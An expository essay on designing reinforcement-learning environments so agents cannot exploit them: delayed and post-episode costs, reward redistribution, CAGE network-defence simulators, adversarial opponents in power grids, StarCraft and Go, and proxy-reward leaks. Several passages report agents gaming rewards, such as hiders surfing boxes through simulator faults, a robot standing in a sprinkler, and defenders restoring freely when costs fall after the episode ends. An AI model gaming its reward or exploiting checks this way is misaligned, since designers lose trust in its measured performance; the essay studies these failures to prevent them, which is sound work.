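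Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) give the theory behind the repair in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*. They distinguish late observations, actions that take effect late, and late costs, and *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) still uses this division. Their results rest on the idea that an environment may collect a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, as long as the designer discounts it properly.

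A charge that arrives 20 steps after a restore must be 1/γ^20 to have a discounted value of 1, which is 8.2 at γ = 0.9 and 1.2 at γ = 0.99. The penalty bound of Thomas and colleagues divides by γ^H for the same reason. If the designer doesn't know which discount factor others will train with, the larger charge is safer here. At γ = 0.99 its discounted value is 6.7, still well below the level at which the defender stops restoring. The smaller charge has a discounted value of only 0.15 at γ = 0.9, which is too low to prevent constant restoring.

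If episodes never end and γ = 0.9, an immediate cost of 0.12 leads to the same best policy as a cost of 1 charged 20 steps later. A fixed delay therefore has no advantage over a smaller immediate cost, and it makes learning harder. A delay is more useful when the size of the cost depends on what happens in the meantime, such as whether anyone needed the server while it was down.

Delaying an action's effect is different from delaying its cost. *Asymptotic Optimality of Semi-Open-Loop Policies in Markov Decision Processes* studies problems with two controls, one that takes effect immediately and one that takes effect after a delay. As the delay grows, choosing the delayed control from a fixed plan, whatever the current state, becomes close to optimal. A designer who adds a very long delay of this kind may therefore make an open-loop routine near-optimal for that control.

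### Costs that fall after the end

If an episode lasts 100 steps and charges arrive 20 steps late, the defender is never charged for restores made in the last 20 steps. Without discounting, always restoring then costs 80 instead of 100, which is still far more than the 25.2 for following the alarm. However, following the alarm for 80 steps and then restoring on every step costs only 21.6, and the defender makes about 18 extra restores without being charged for them. In episodes of 24 steps or fewer, always restoring costs less than following the alarm.

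*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reduces this problem to two states. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state has no exit and gives −1 at every step. An agent that knows how much time remains learns to wait and jump on the last step, so it collects the reward and avoids the penalties. Similarly, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to dive forward just before time ran out. It gained some distance, and the episode ended before it could fall.

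A designer can close this leak by charging all outstanding costs on the last step. Under Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's principle, a cost due m steps after that is charged at γ^m times its face value. If γ is below 1, charging the full face value would penalize restores near the end more than earlier ones. At γ = 0.9, measured from the step on which the agent makes each restore, one on the final step would count about eight times as much as one at the start.

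The other remedy is to treat the time limit as a cut-off rather than an ending. Many learning algorithms update the value of a state towards r + γv(s′), where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending nothing follows, so the target is r alone. Pardo and colleagues argue that the algorithm should keep γv(s′) when the time limit interrupts a task that would otherwise continue. The estimate then accounts for rewards after the cut-off, including pending penalties if the agent can observe them.

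The main tests used PPO. With this change, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The method depends on reliable value estimates, so the agent needs to have explored the states where episodes stop.

If the task really ends at the time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time is left. Without that information, situations that look identical to the agent lead to different returns, which disrupts learning. In one Hopper test without discounting, an agent that couldn't see the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect its alive bonus. But a defender that can see the remaining time also knows exactly when restores become free because their costs would arrive after the episode ends. A designer who adds this information should therefore also apply any outstanding costs at the end of the episode.

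When episodes have a fixed length, an agent can't learn about consequences beyond the last step, so it favours short-term wins. Hicks and colleagues raise this problem for network defence, where some attackers wait months or years inside a network before they act. For those cases, their guidelines suggest considering tasks with no fixed end.

### Debts the agent can't see

Suppose the defender sees only the alarm, and each charge arrives 20 steps after its restore with nothing to link the two. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next observation, and neither reflects the charge that a restore has just incurred. The charge that arrives now depends on what the defender did 20 steps ago, so it is almost the same whether the defender restores or waits. The learner therefore moves towards always restoring, the best policy at c = 0. This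 happens even at γ = 0.99, where the delayed charge is large enough to make following the alarm the better policy.

A learner that evaluates actions by each episode's total return counts the late charge. But that total also includes charges for many other restores, so the learner needs a lot of episodes to separate their effects.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes adding the agent's most recent actions to its observation as a standard remedy for late observations and late actions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that this lets ordinary algorithms work without changing the best policy. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the delay, reaching 1,048,576 with two actions and a delay of 20 steps.

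Late charges allow a simpler solution, because charges the defender has already incurred don't affect what it should do next. One extra number is enough, the discounted total of all pending charges. It rises as soon as the defender restores, so the learner can connect the restore with the later charge. A designer can also use the negative of this total as the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's reward-shaping scheme, which moves each charge to the step that caused it. However, their scheme requires the potential to be zero in final states, which cancels any charges still pending. The defender therefore still avoids charges due after the episode ends.

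*NutriRL* (Khan, Palika and Chakravarthy, 2026) describes an environment in which an agent accepts or refuses a food item at each of 50 steps, trying to reach a target for carbohydrates, fats and proteins without exceeding it. The body absorbs each item gradually over later steps. The agent sees what the body has absorbed so far, but not the food still being digested or the target.

Without a delay, all four learning algorithms settled on three to five items per episode. Even with the shortest delays, averaging four to seven steps, SAC ate about 25 items and almost always overshot the target. An agent that chose at random whether to eat at each step would also average 25 of 50, and SAC's choices stayed highly random throughout training. SAC seems to have learned almost nothing about when to eat, rather than settling on a constant action. PPO did better but also ate too much as delays grew.

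Khan and colleagues then gave PPO a memory of earlier steps. This reduced overeating at medium and long delays, but not to the level seen with no delay. The end-of-episode leak may have contributed to the remaining gap. The longest delays for fat averaged 18 to 20 steps, so the body would not absorb much of the fat from late meals before the episode ended.

Hidden delays do little lasting damage in a simpler problem. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. Their algorithm repeats each option for a long stretch, so that most rewards arriving in that stretch come from that option, and gradually drops the worse options. If the learner knows the average delay, or a limit on it, the extra loss caused by the delay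 grows with the number of options and the delay but hardly with the length of the experiment.

Repeating one action can therefore be a sensible way to learn about delayed costs. But the proof doesn't apply to the one-machine example, because each action there also changes the machine's state.

### Tracing a late cost to its cause

When the designer can't show a pending penalty to the agent, the agent can try to work out which actions caused it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that algorithms that pass value estimates back from step to step may need exponentially more updates as the delay grows. Their method moves the reward to the action responsible for it.

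A neural network with memory, trained on completed episodes, predicts the final return at every step from everything that has happened so far. The change in its prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward for that step. A correction at the end keeps each episode's total reward equal to its original return, so the best policies stay the same.

In the one-machine example, a well-trained network would lower its prediction by 1 when the defender restores, so the defender would lose 1 immediately. The delay wouldn't shrink this penalty because the method assumes no discounting. However, the method can't account for penalties that would arrive after the episode ends. The network would learn that restores in the last 20 steps don't reduce the return, so the defender would receive no penalty for them.

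One test of RUDDER gave an agent 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two mattered. The right pair of moves lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while every other pair earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned exponentially faster than the methods it was compared with, including potential-based reward shaping.

The results on 52 Atari games were less clear-cut. Adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23, with three training runs per game. It improved scores considerably on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method may not help when rewards aren't delayed, has difficulty with very long episodes and can introduce false rewards.

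*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews simpler successors. One spreads the return evenly over all steps, and another fits step rewards to random parts of each episode.

### Scoring the whole episode

Recent toolkits for building environments let designers score an episode as a whole. In Verifiers, a toolkit for training language models, reward functions evaluate complete attempts. OpenEnv's *Rubrics* describes a component that stores every action and observation, gives a reward of 0 by default until the episode ends, then calculates a score. Dhyaneesh DS points out that this suits GRPO, a training method for language models that scores each complete attempt before updating the model.

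A scorer of this kind can count every restore, including those in the last 20 steps that would otherwise go uncounted. But it doesn't show which actions were responsible for the score. In OpenEnv's basic example, every step receives the final score, so a needless restore and a well-timed one in the same episode are scored the same.

A ready-made alternative is to discount the final score backwards from the end of the episode. In an episode of 100 steps, the first action receives 37 per cent of the final score at γ = 0.99 but 0.003 per cent at γ = 0.9. A designer who knows when each cost arose can use a more accurate rule.

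OpenEnv also warns that if the environment never marks an episode as finished, it never calculates the score. An agent that can postpone the ending could use this to avoid a bad result, so the designer needs a time limit that triggers the scoring.

### Actions that take time in CAGE Challenge 4

TTCP, a defence research partnership of five countries, built delay into the actions in its *CAGE Challenge 4*, which belongs to the same competition series as CAGE 2. Five defenders protect separate parts of a network for 500 steps while simulated users try to work on it.

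| Defender's action | Duration in steps |
|---|---|
| Monitor the network | 1 |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 |
| Analyse a host | 2 |
| Set up a decoy | 2 |
| Remove an attacker's processes | 3 |
| Restore a host | 5 |

A defender can't cancel an action once it has started. Each restore takes five steps, so a defender that restores constantly can complete at most 100 per episode. It needs 80 steps to restore every host in a zone with the maximum of 16, and it can't respond anywhere else during that time. An attacker needs only four steps to exploit a service and two more to gain full control of the host.

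The users add a penalty that depends on when and where the defender restores a host. Users' work fails if their host is unavailable, and the defenders lose 1 point for each failure in most zones, or 10 in an operational zone during its own mission. By TTCP's description, a five-step restore there could lose them up to 50 points if the user tries to work on every step, while restoring an idle machine disrupts no work. CAGE Challenge's tutorials sometimes shorten actions to one step to show results quickly, but competitors may not do this in their submissions.

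Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the way the simulator handles these durations can mislead a learner. If a defender orders an action while it is still busy, the simulator drops the order without reporting an error. A dropped restore still incurs the same penalty of 1 as a restore that runs. TTCP's reward tables don't list this penalty, and the documented observation doesn't show whether the defender is busy. A defender that orders a restore on every step would complete 100 restores but be penalized for 500.

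The two leading published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, avoid the problem because their own code checks whether they are busy. Rice and colleagues switched off those checks without retraining. KEEP, which normally loses about 191 points per episode, lost almost 100 more. H-MARL Expert, which normally loses about 131, lost 146 more, even though it carried out the same action on every step as before.

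The check also affected training. In four paired runs, KEEP without the check was ahead of KEEP with it after 100 updates, but behind from 200 updates on. Rice and colleagues tested a supervisor that sent extra restore orders to both defenders. Against an especially destructive attacker, KEEP carried out 60.5 per cent of these orders and H-MARL Expert 35.8 per cent. Sending orders only to idle defenders improved KEEP's score by 173 points per episode and H-MARL Expert's by 316.

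A designer can avoid most of this trouble by showing the agent when it is busy, blocking new orders until it is free, and applying action costs only to actions that run. Hicks and colleagues also recommend blocking invalid actions, and they point out that discount factors are usually applied as if every step lasted equally long. If the environment treats a five-step restore as a single decision, the designer should discount what follows by γ^5 rather than γ.

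## Can an opponent make repetition unprofitable?

Designers fix penalties and action costs in advance, so an agent that finds a routine with a good return can repeat it indefinitely. An opponent can lower that return if it detects and exploits the routine.

### Guarding two sites

In a simple guarding game, a defender chooses one of two sites, A or B, to guard each round, and an attacker chooses one to attack at the same time. The defender loses 1 point if the attacked site is unguarded and nothing otherwise.

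Suppose a scripted attacker picks A 80 per cent of the time. The defender's best response, meaning the policy with the highest return against this attacker, is to guard A every round, which loses 0.2 per round on average. But an attacker that learns this habit will attack B every time, and the same defender will then lose 1 per round.

The defender can protect itself with a mixed strategy, which chooses actions at random with set probabilities. If it guards each site half the time, every attack has an even chance of hitting the unguarded site, so the defender loses an average of 0.5 per round against any attacker. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because the attacker can also choose at random.

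The exploitability of a policy is the gap between its loss against the most damaging opponent and the smallest loss that any policy can guarantee. Always guarding A has an exploitability of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Defender's policy | Loss against the script | Loss against an attacker who learns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Guard A at random, 80% of the time | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
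| Alternate between A and B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Guard A at random, 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Against the script, the even mix loses 0.3 more per round than always guarding A, so training a defender only against that script does not favor the even mix.

A defender who alternates between two sites covers both equally often, but an attacker who remembers the last round can predict the next one. An attacker who only counts how often the defender guards each site can't tell alternation from random guarding. The opponent therefore needs enough memory to detect the routine it is supposed to discourage.

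The even mix is itself a simple policy that ignores every observation, so the opponent penalizes predictability but not simplicity. A learning opponent can still increase the advantage of skill. Suppose a warning light shows which site is about to be attacked, so a defender that follows the light loses nothing. Compared with the best policy that ignores the light, following it saves 0.2 per round against the scripted attacker and 0.5 against an attacker that learns.

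### What the repeated action leaves exposed

The attacker can exploit repetition in the guarding game because guarding A always leaves B exposed. In the one-machine example, restoring at every step ensures that the machine is never compromised at the end of a step, so no attacker can make constant restoring unprofitable when c = 0.

A stronger attacker can push the defender towards constant restoring, because a silent alarm is less reassuring when break-ins are more likely. Suppose c = 1 and the chance of a break-in is above two-thirds. Even if the alarm stays silent, a machine that was clean at the start of a step is more likely than not to be compromised after the attacker's move. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of more than 1, while restoring costs 1, so the best policy is to restore at every step.

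### Scheduled, reactive and trained opponents

The simplest way to add pressure is to raise the difficulty on a schedule. The designer chooses in advance when attacks become more frequent or harder to predict, and these changes happen whatever the agent does. In the guarding game, the attacker might pick A 80 per cent of the time at first, then 70, then 60. Always guarding A remains the best response throughout, although its loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the schedule later favours B, the defender can switch to always guarding B. Against any opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy, at least one best response involves no randomness, so a schedule can help an agent learn but doesn't force it to become unpredictable.

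A reactive opponent follows a rule that escalates when the agent repeats itself. Suppose the scripted attacker attacks B whenever the defender has just guarded A twice in a row. A defender that always guards A now loses 1 per round from the third round on. But a defender that repeats the cycle A, A, B loses 0.2 in each of the first two rounds and nothing in the third, for an average of 0.13. The rule has replaced the constant-action policy with a longer open-loop policy that loses less than the defender did before the designer added the rule. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to choose its target after two guards of A, the same cycle loses 0.3 per round and is still the best policy.

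*Autonomous VulnOps for MCP gateways* (2026), a hackathon project, uses a reactive opponent to train a language model that screens requests to software tools. After the model blocks an attack, the environment changes the attack's form, and the difficulty rises in three phases. These changes don't affect a defender that blocks every request, so only the rewards can discourage that policy. The defender gets 0.5 for stopping an attack and 0.2 for allowing a harmless request. It loses 0.4 for blocking a harmless request and 1 for allowing an attack. At these values, blocking everything earns more than allowing everything when more than two in seven requests are attacks. The project reports that rewards rose and stabilised during training, but it doesn't compare them with results from training against fixed attacks, so the benefit of the reactive opponent is unknown.

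A trained opponent learns from the agent's behaviour. The designer gives it a reward that rises when the agent's reward falls. In the simplest procedure, the designer freezes the agent and trains the opponent against it, then freezes the opponent and retrains the agent, and repeats both steps. The opponent can find weaknesses the designer never thought of, but it needs its own training time.

For network defence, Hicks and colleagues recommend fixed attackers, such as the two scripted ones in CAGE 2, only for early debugging. They expect policies trained solely against such attackers to fail in new settings. They advise using attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt, and training attackers and defenders together where possible. They also suggest language models as a source of varied attackers. These recommendations are the judgement of experienced practitioners, and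 the strongest experimental evidence for them comes from outside network defence.

### Cutting lines in a power grid

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which an agent operates a simulated electricity grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which ran in five-minute steps over simulated weeks. The agent can reroute power through substations cheaply or change generator output at a higher cost. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects, which can overload other lines and lead to a blackout. The rules also limit how often the agent can act on the same equipment.

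The obvious constant-action policy here is to do nothing, and the organisers set its score to 0. An immediate blackout scores −100. Completing the week scores 80, with up to 20 more for running the grid cheaply. An agent therefore gets a positive score only if its actions improve on inaction.

In running a power grid, doing nothing is often the right choice at a given step. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (*Learning to Run Power Networks*, 2026) note that since an early competition entry, L2RPN solutions have intervened only when the load on a line passes a threshold. On a small grid with 14 substations, an agent that never acted survived 847 of 8,064 steps, while a basic DQN agent survived only 89. The best agent, which was trained on a simple survival reward and searched ahead before acting, survived 7,937 steps.

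One track of the 2020 contest added an opponent that cuts one of ten power lines for four hours, starting at a random time each day (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*). It is more likely to cut lines carrying more than their usual load. The agent can therefore influence which line the opponent cuts, but the opponent's rule for choosing stays the same whatever policy the agent learns. The organisers limited the opponent to one line at a time because one that could cut lines at every step would probably make the task impossible.

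Omnes and colleagues ran agents from two contests, one with the opponent and one without, under both sets of conditions.

| Agent | Contest it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet, the winner | With opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | With opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | With opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | Without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |
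| Simple line-reconnecting baseline | Neither | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Do nothing | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The agent from the contest without an opponent lost two-thirds of its score when lines began to fail, while the winner of the contest with the opponent lost only about a seventh. Omnes and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because it includes only one strong agent that hadn't prepared for attacks. The do-nothing agent scores zero by definition, so its scores don't show how much sooner it fails under attack.

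The agents also used the opponent in different ways. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that binbinchen's developers ran simulations with the opponent present to narrow the agent's choices to 208 of the most useful substation reconfigurations, about 0.3 per cent of the total. When Omnes and colleagues tested how well each agent had prepared the grid for the loss of any one line, only the winner clearly beat the simple baseline. They suspect that the others relied on repairing the damage after a line was cut.

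The first version of the opponent was still partly predictable because it attacked exactly once a day. After an attack, the agent could count on a quiet period until the next day began. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers changed the opponent for the next contest to stop agents from adapting to such habits. Attacks now came about once a day on average, but their timing varied, and they lasted between two and eight hours. To keep the contest fair, every participant faced the same attack times and durations in the final test. The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks.

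### Training against a script or a learner

A random script may still miss the attacks that do the most damage. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an attacker to choose which power line to cut. The attacker observes the grid's state and receives the negative of the defender's reward. It can attack once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and can't cut lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

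The winner of the 2020 contest that included the opponent survived 104 steps under random cuts at this rate, down from the full 864, and only 7 under the trained attacker. The difference shows how much more damage well-chosen cuts can do than random ones. These attacks came much more often than those in the contest, so the agent may still have learned something from the contest's opponent.

Pan, Lee and colleagues then retrained the winner of an earlier contest against different attackers. The table shows how many of the 864 steps it survived on average. The "weighted" attacker cuts lines at random but favours those carrying more power.

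| Attacker in training | No attacks | Random attacks | Weighted attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Practice against either script helped against both scripts but not against the trained attacker. Practice against the trained attacker helped in every test, including the one without attacks. This is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters, at least on this grid.

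Training against the attacker may have taught the defender something about the grid itself. An attacker trained only against this defender also cut another agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, so it had probably found lines that are important whichever agent runs the grid. But Pan, Lee and colleagues kept the attacker fixed while they retrained the defender, and did not then train a new attacker against the improved defender, so a different attack may still defeat it.

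### Going round in strategic circles

Training both sides in turn avoids a fixed opponent, but the policies can cycle without improving. In the guarding game, an attacker facing a defender that always guards A learns to attack B. The defender then switches to B, the attacker switches to A, and the defender returns to A. Each change is a best response to the opponent's latest policy, yet the defender's exploitability stays at 0.5. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can cycle in the same way. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the agent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, each time forgetting how to beat an older version.

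One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all earlier policies. In the guarding game, a defender that has faced attackers at both sites can't settle on guarding only one, and over time the mixture moves towards guarding each site half the time. In larger games, however, many old policies are so weak that the agent learns little from playing against them.

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play wasn't enough for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead trained a league of agents with different jobs:

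- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players from the whole league. The rest are against old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the main agents. They usually play the current versions, but if they win less than 20 per cent of the time, they play half their games against older versions.
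- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat the whole league.

When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, the system saves a copy as a permanent opponent. The exploiter then returns to its starting policy, learned from human games, and resumes training. League exploiters follow a similar rule but return to their starting policy only a quarter of the time. Restarting encourages the exploiters to find new strategies instead of refining an old one.

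The main agents play more often against past opponents that tend to beat them. If x is the agent's chance of winning, the opponent's weight is (1 − x)^p, and a larger p favours the hardest opponents more. At p = 1, an agent that beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time plays about 7, 33 and 60 per cent of these games against them. The main agent therefore often faces a rare strategy that exploits it, whereas an even mixture might include that strategy too seldom to matter.

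The league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents did better against separate test opponents that followed human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents had become harder to exploit.

The exploiters' decline is ambiguous, though. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II league, notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely keep up with the main agents, and argues that their computing time could have been better used. TStarBot-X's own exploiters kept training and remained competitive. If an exploiter has to start again while the main agent keeps improving, it may fail because the main agent no longer has the weakness or because there wasn't enough time to find it. The games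 against humans don't settle the question either, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and its opponents couldn't study it over repeated matches.

### Weak players who beat strong programs

Go provides a more direct test. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo fixed and trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and trained first against older, weaker versions, then against stronger ones.

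The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passes and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

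Both attackers lose to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Ordinary playing strength is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a program is. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the cyclic attack also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and other strong Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. Even without search, a May 2023 version trained this way beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether such defences also stop new attackers.

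They also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's practice games were against the attacker. The table shows how often new attackers won. More search generally makes KataGo stronger, and it is already superhuman at 64 search steps per move.

| KataGo's defence | New attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
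|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

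In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then cannot capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training this attacker took 6 per cent of the computing power used for the KataGo version it beat. The separately trained attacker in the last row took less than 5 per cent.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series most of the time, and the separately trained attacker needed far more computing power to succeed when KataGo searched more. But learning to defend against one ring didn't teach KataGo to defend against slightly different ones, even though people handle the differences easily.

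All nine attackers in the series used some form of the cyclic attack, and each started from its predecessor's policy. Tseng and colleagues think that three of them got stuck in local optima, making the KataGo versions they faced look safer than they were. Similarly, in the guarding game, always guarding B is the best response to a trained attacker that always attacks B. AlphaStar's resets address part of this problem, but a reset attacker may find the same easy strategy again.

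Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but the cyclic attack still worked. They suggest that self-play itself may be responsible, because playing only opponents with the same blind spots gives an agent little incentive to correct them.

### Why a purely hostile designer fails

An opponent can also design the agent's tasks, for example by placing the walls in a maze. If it earns reward whenever the agent fails, it can wall off the goal. The agent then gets the same return whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

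Suppose the warning light in the guarding game is working, but a half-trained defender guards the right site only 60 per cent of the time. A task generator can order an attack on one site or on both at once. If it orders both, the defender loses 1 whichever site it guards.

| Task | Defender's loss | Smallest possible loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Attacks on both sites | 1 | 1 | 0 |

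A hostile generator attacks both sites because that causes the larger loss. Always guarding A is then as good as any other policy, so repetition does no harm. A generator that selects for high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, attacks only one site, and the defender can learn to handle that.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second agent. The generator creates a task, and both agents attempt it. The estimated regret is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. The first agent learns to raise its own return, while the generator and the second agent learn to increase the gap. If the second agent loses only 0.1 on the single attack, the generator earns 0.3 for that task and nothing for the impossible one. As the first agent improves, the generator has to find harder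 tasks that the second agent can still do.

The regret estimate is accurate only if the second agent performs well. If both agents always guard A, both lose 1 when the attack comes at B. The estimated regret is then 0, although a defender that followed the light would lose nothing. The generator therefore has no incentive to choose the task that would expose their shared habit.

In two-player games, the difficulty also depends on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the environment and the opponent together, because the same opponent may be easy to beat on one map and hard on another.

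### Hide-and-seek and faults in the simulator

Even when both sides keep improving, they may do so by exploiting the simulator. OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place.

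The seekers then found a flaw in the simulator that let an agent move while holding the box it stood on, and the box moved with it. They "surfed" on boxes to the shelters until the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well. In other runs, hiders used faulty contact physics to push ramps out of the play area.

Competition gave each team a reason to abandon a routine once the other could counter it, but no reason to avoid exploiting software faults. Some hiders learned to grab a box and keep running away from the play area, so the seekers couldn't catch them. The designers stopped this by adding a penalty for leaving the area.

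## Where do environments with penalties still leak?

An adaptive attacker can't make constant restoring unprofitable, because constant restoring leaves it nothing to exploit. A designer could instead penalize repetition. In the one-machine example, suppose a restore costs 0.1, and each restore that directly follows another costs a further 0.3. Always restoring now costs 0.4 per step. But a defender can ignore the alarm and restore on every second step without ever incurring the surcharge. Its restores cost 0.05 per step, and the machine is compromised at the end of one step in twenty, which adds another 0.1 per step. The total of 0.15 is below the 0.19 for restoring when the alarm goes off, so the defender still does better by ignoring the alarm.

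| Policy | 0.1 per restore | 0.1 plus surcharge | 0.4 per restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restore | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Restore every second step | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Restore on alarm | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Restore every second step, and on any alarm in between | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The best policy under the surcharge (last row) makes some use of the alarm, but it restores on 51 per cent of steps, compared with 9 per cent for a defender who only follows the alarm. Raising the surcharge from 0.3 to 30 wouldn't change the cost of the two-step routine. A flat cost of 0.4 works better because it applies to every restore. If restoring interrupts users, it does so whether the previous restore was one step ago or two.

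### Ways around a narrow charge

The surcharge was easy to avoid partly because a single wait reset it. If it started only with the third restore in a row, a cycle of two restores and one wait would cost 0.13 per step. Making the surcharge take longer to reset helps. If it applies to any restore within two steps of the previous one, the lowest-cost routine that ignores the alarm restores every third step and costs 0.23, which is more than following the alarm.

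The defender may also have a substitute for the action that carries the surcharge. Suppose the surcharge applies only to repeating the same action, and the defender can reinstall the machine with the same effect as restoring it and at the same base cost of 0.1. Alternating between the two then costs 0.1 per step, as always restoring did before the surcharge. Trained defenders do make similar switches. Bates and colleagues' agents, for example, replaced restores with lower-cost decoys. A penalty for lost service would apply to both restoring and reinstalling.

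Other leaks come from penalising a visible sign of a fault instead of the fault itself. If the defender loses 2 points whenever the alarm sounds but can mute the alarm, it can stop the penalties while the attacker still controls the machine. Laidlaw and colleagues tested an agent in a small gridworld with this kind of flaw. A robot is meant to water tomatoes, but the proxy reward also favours standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. Training on the proxy gave a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for an ordinary watering policy. Penalties that fall after an episode ends leave a similar gap, since the defender never receives them.

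### Does a leak-proof reward exist?

For an agent that may randomise, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues leaves only two kinds of unhackable proxy: one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and one that gives every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the second.)

The theorem follows because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. In the one-machine example, the cost per step is c times the share of steps with a restore, plus 2 times the share that end compromised. Suppose the true restore cost is 1, but the designer sets c to 0.5.

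| Policy | Proxy cost, c = 0.5 | True cost, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore on alarm | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Restore every second step | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Restore every third step | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Always restore | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Never restore | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The two timers appear in opposite orders. Over six steps, the faster timer makes one more restore and leaves 0.28 fewer compromised steps, worth 0.56, so it ranks higher when a restore costs less than 0.56 and lower when it costs more. For two costs on the same side of 0.56, such as 0.7 and 0.8, some other pair of policies breaks even at a cost between them. Such a pair always exists if the agent may randomise, because it can then mix policies in any proportion.

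Skalse and colleagues considered whether a designer could escape the theorem by ignoring policies with a low proxy reward, since training is unlikely to end there, or by ignoring policies that act very randomly. The theorem applies in both cases, because the remaining policies can still vary slightly in every direction.

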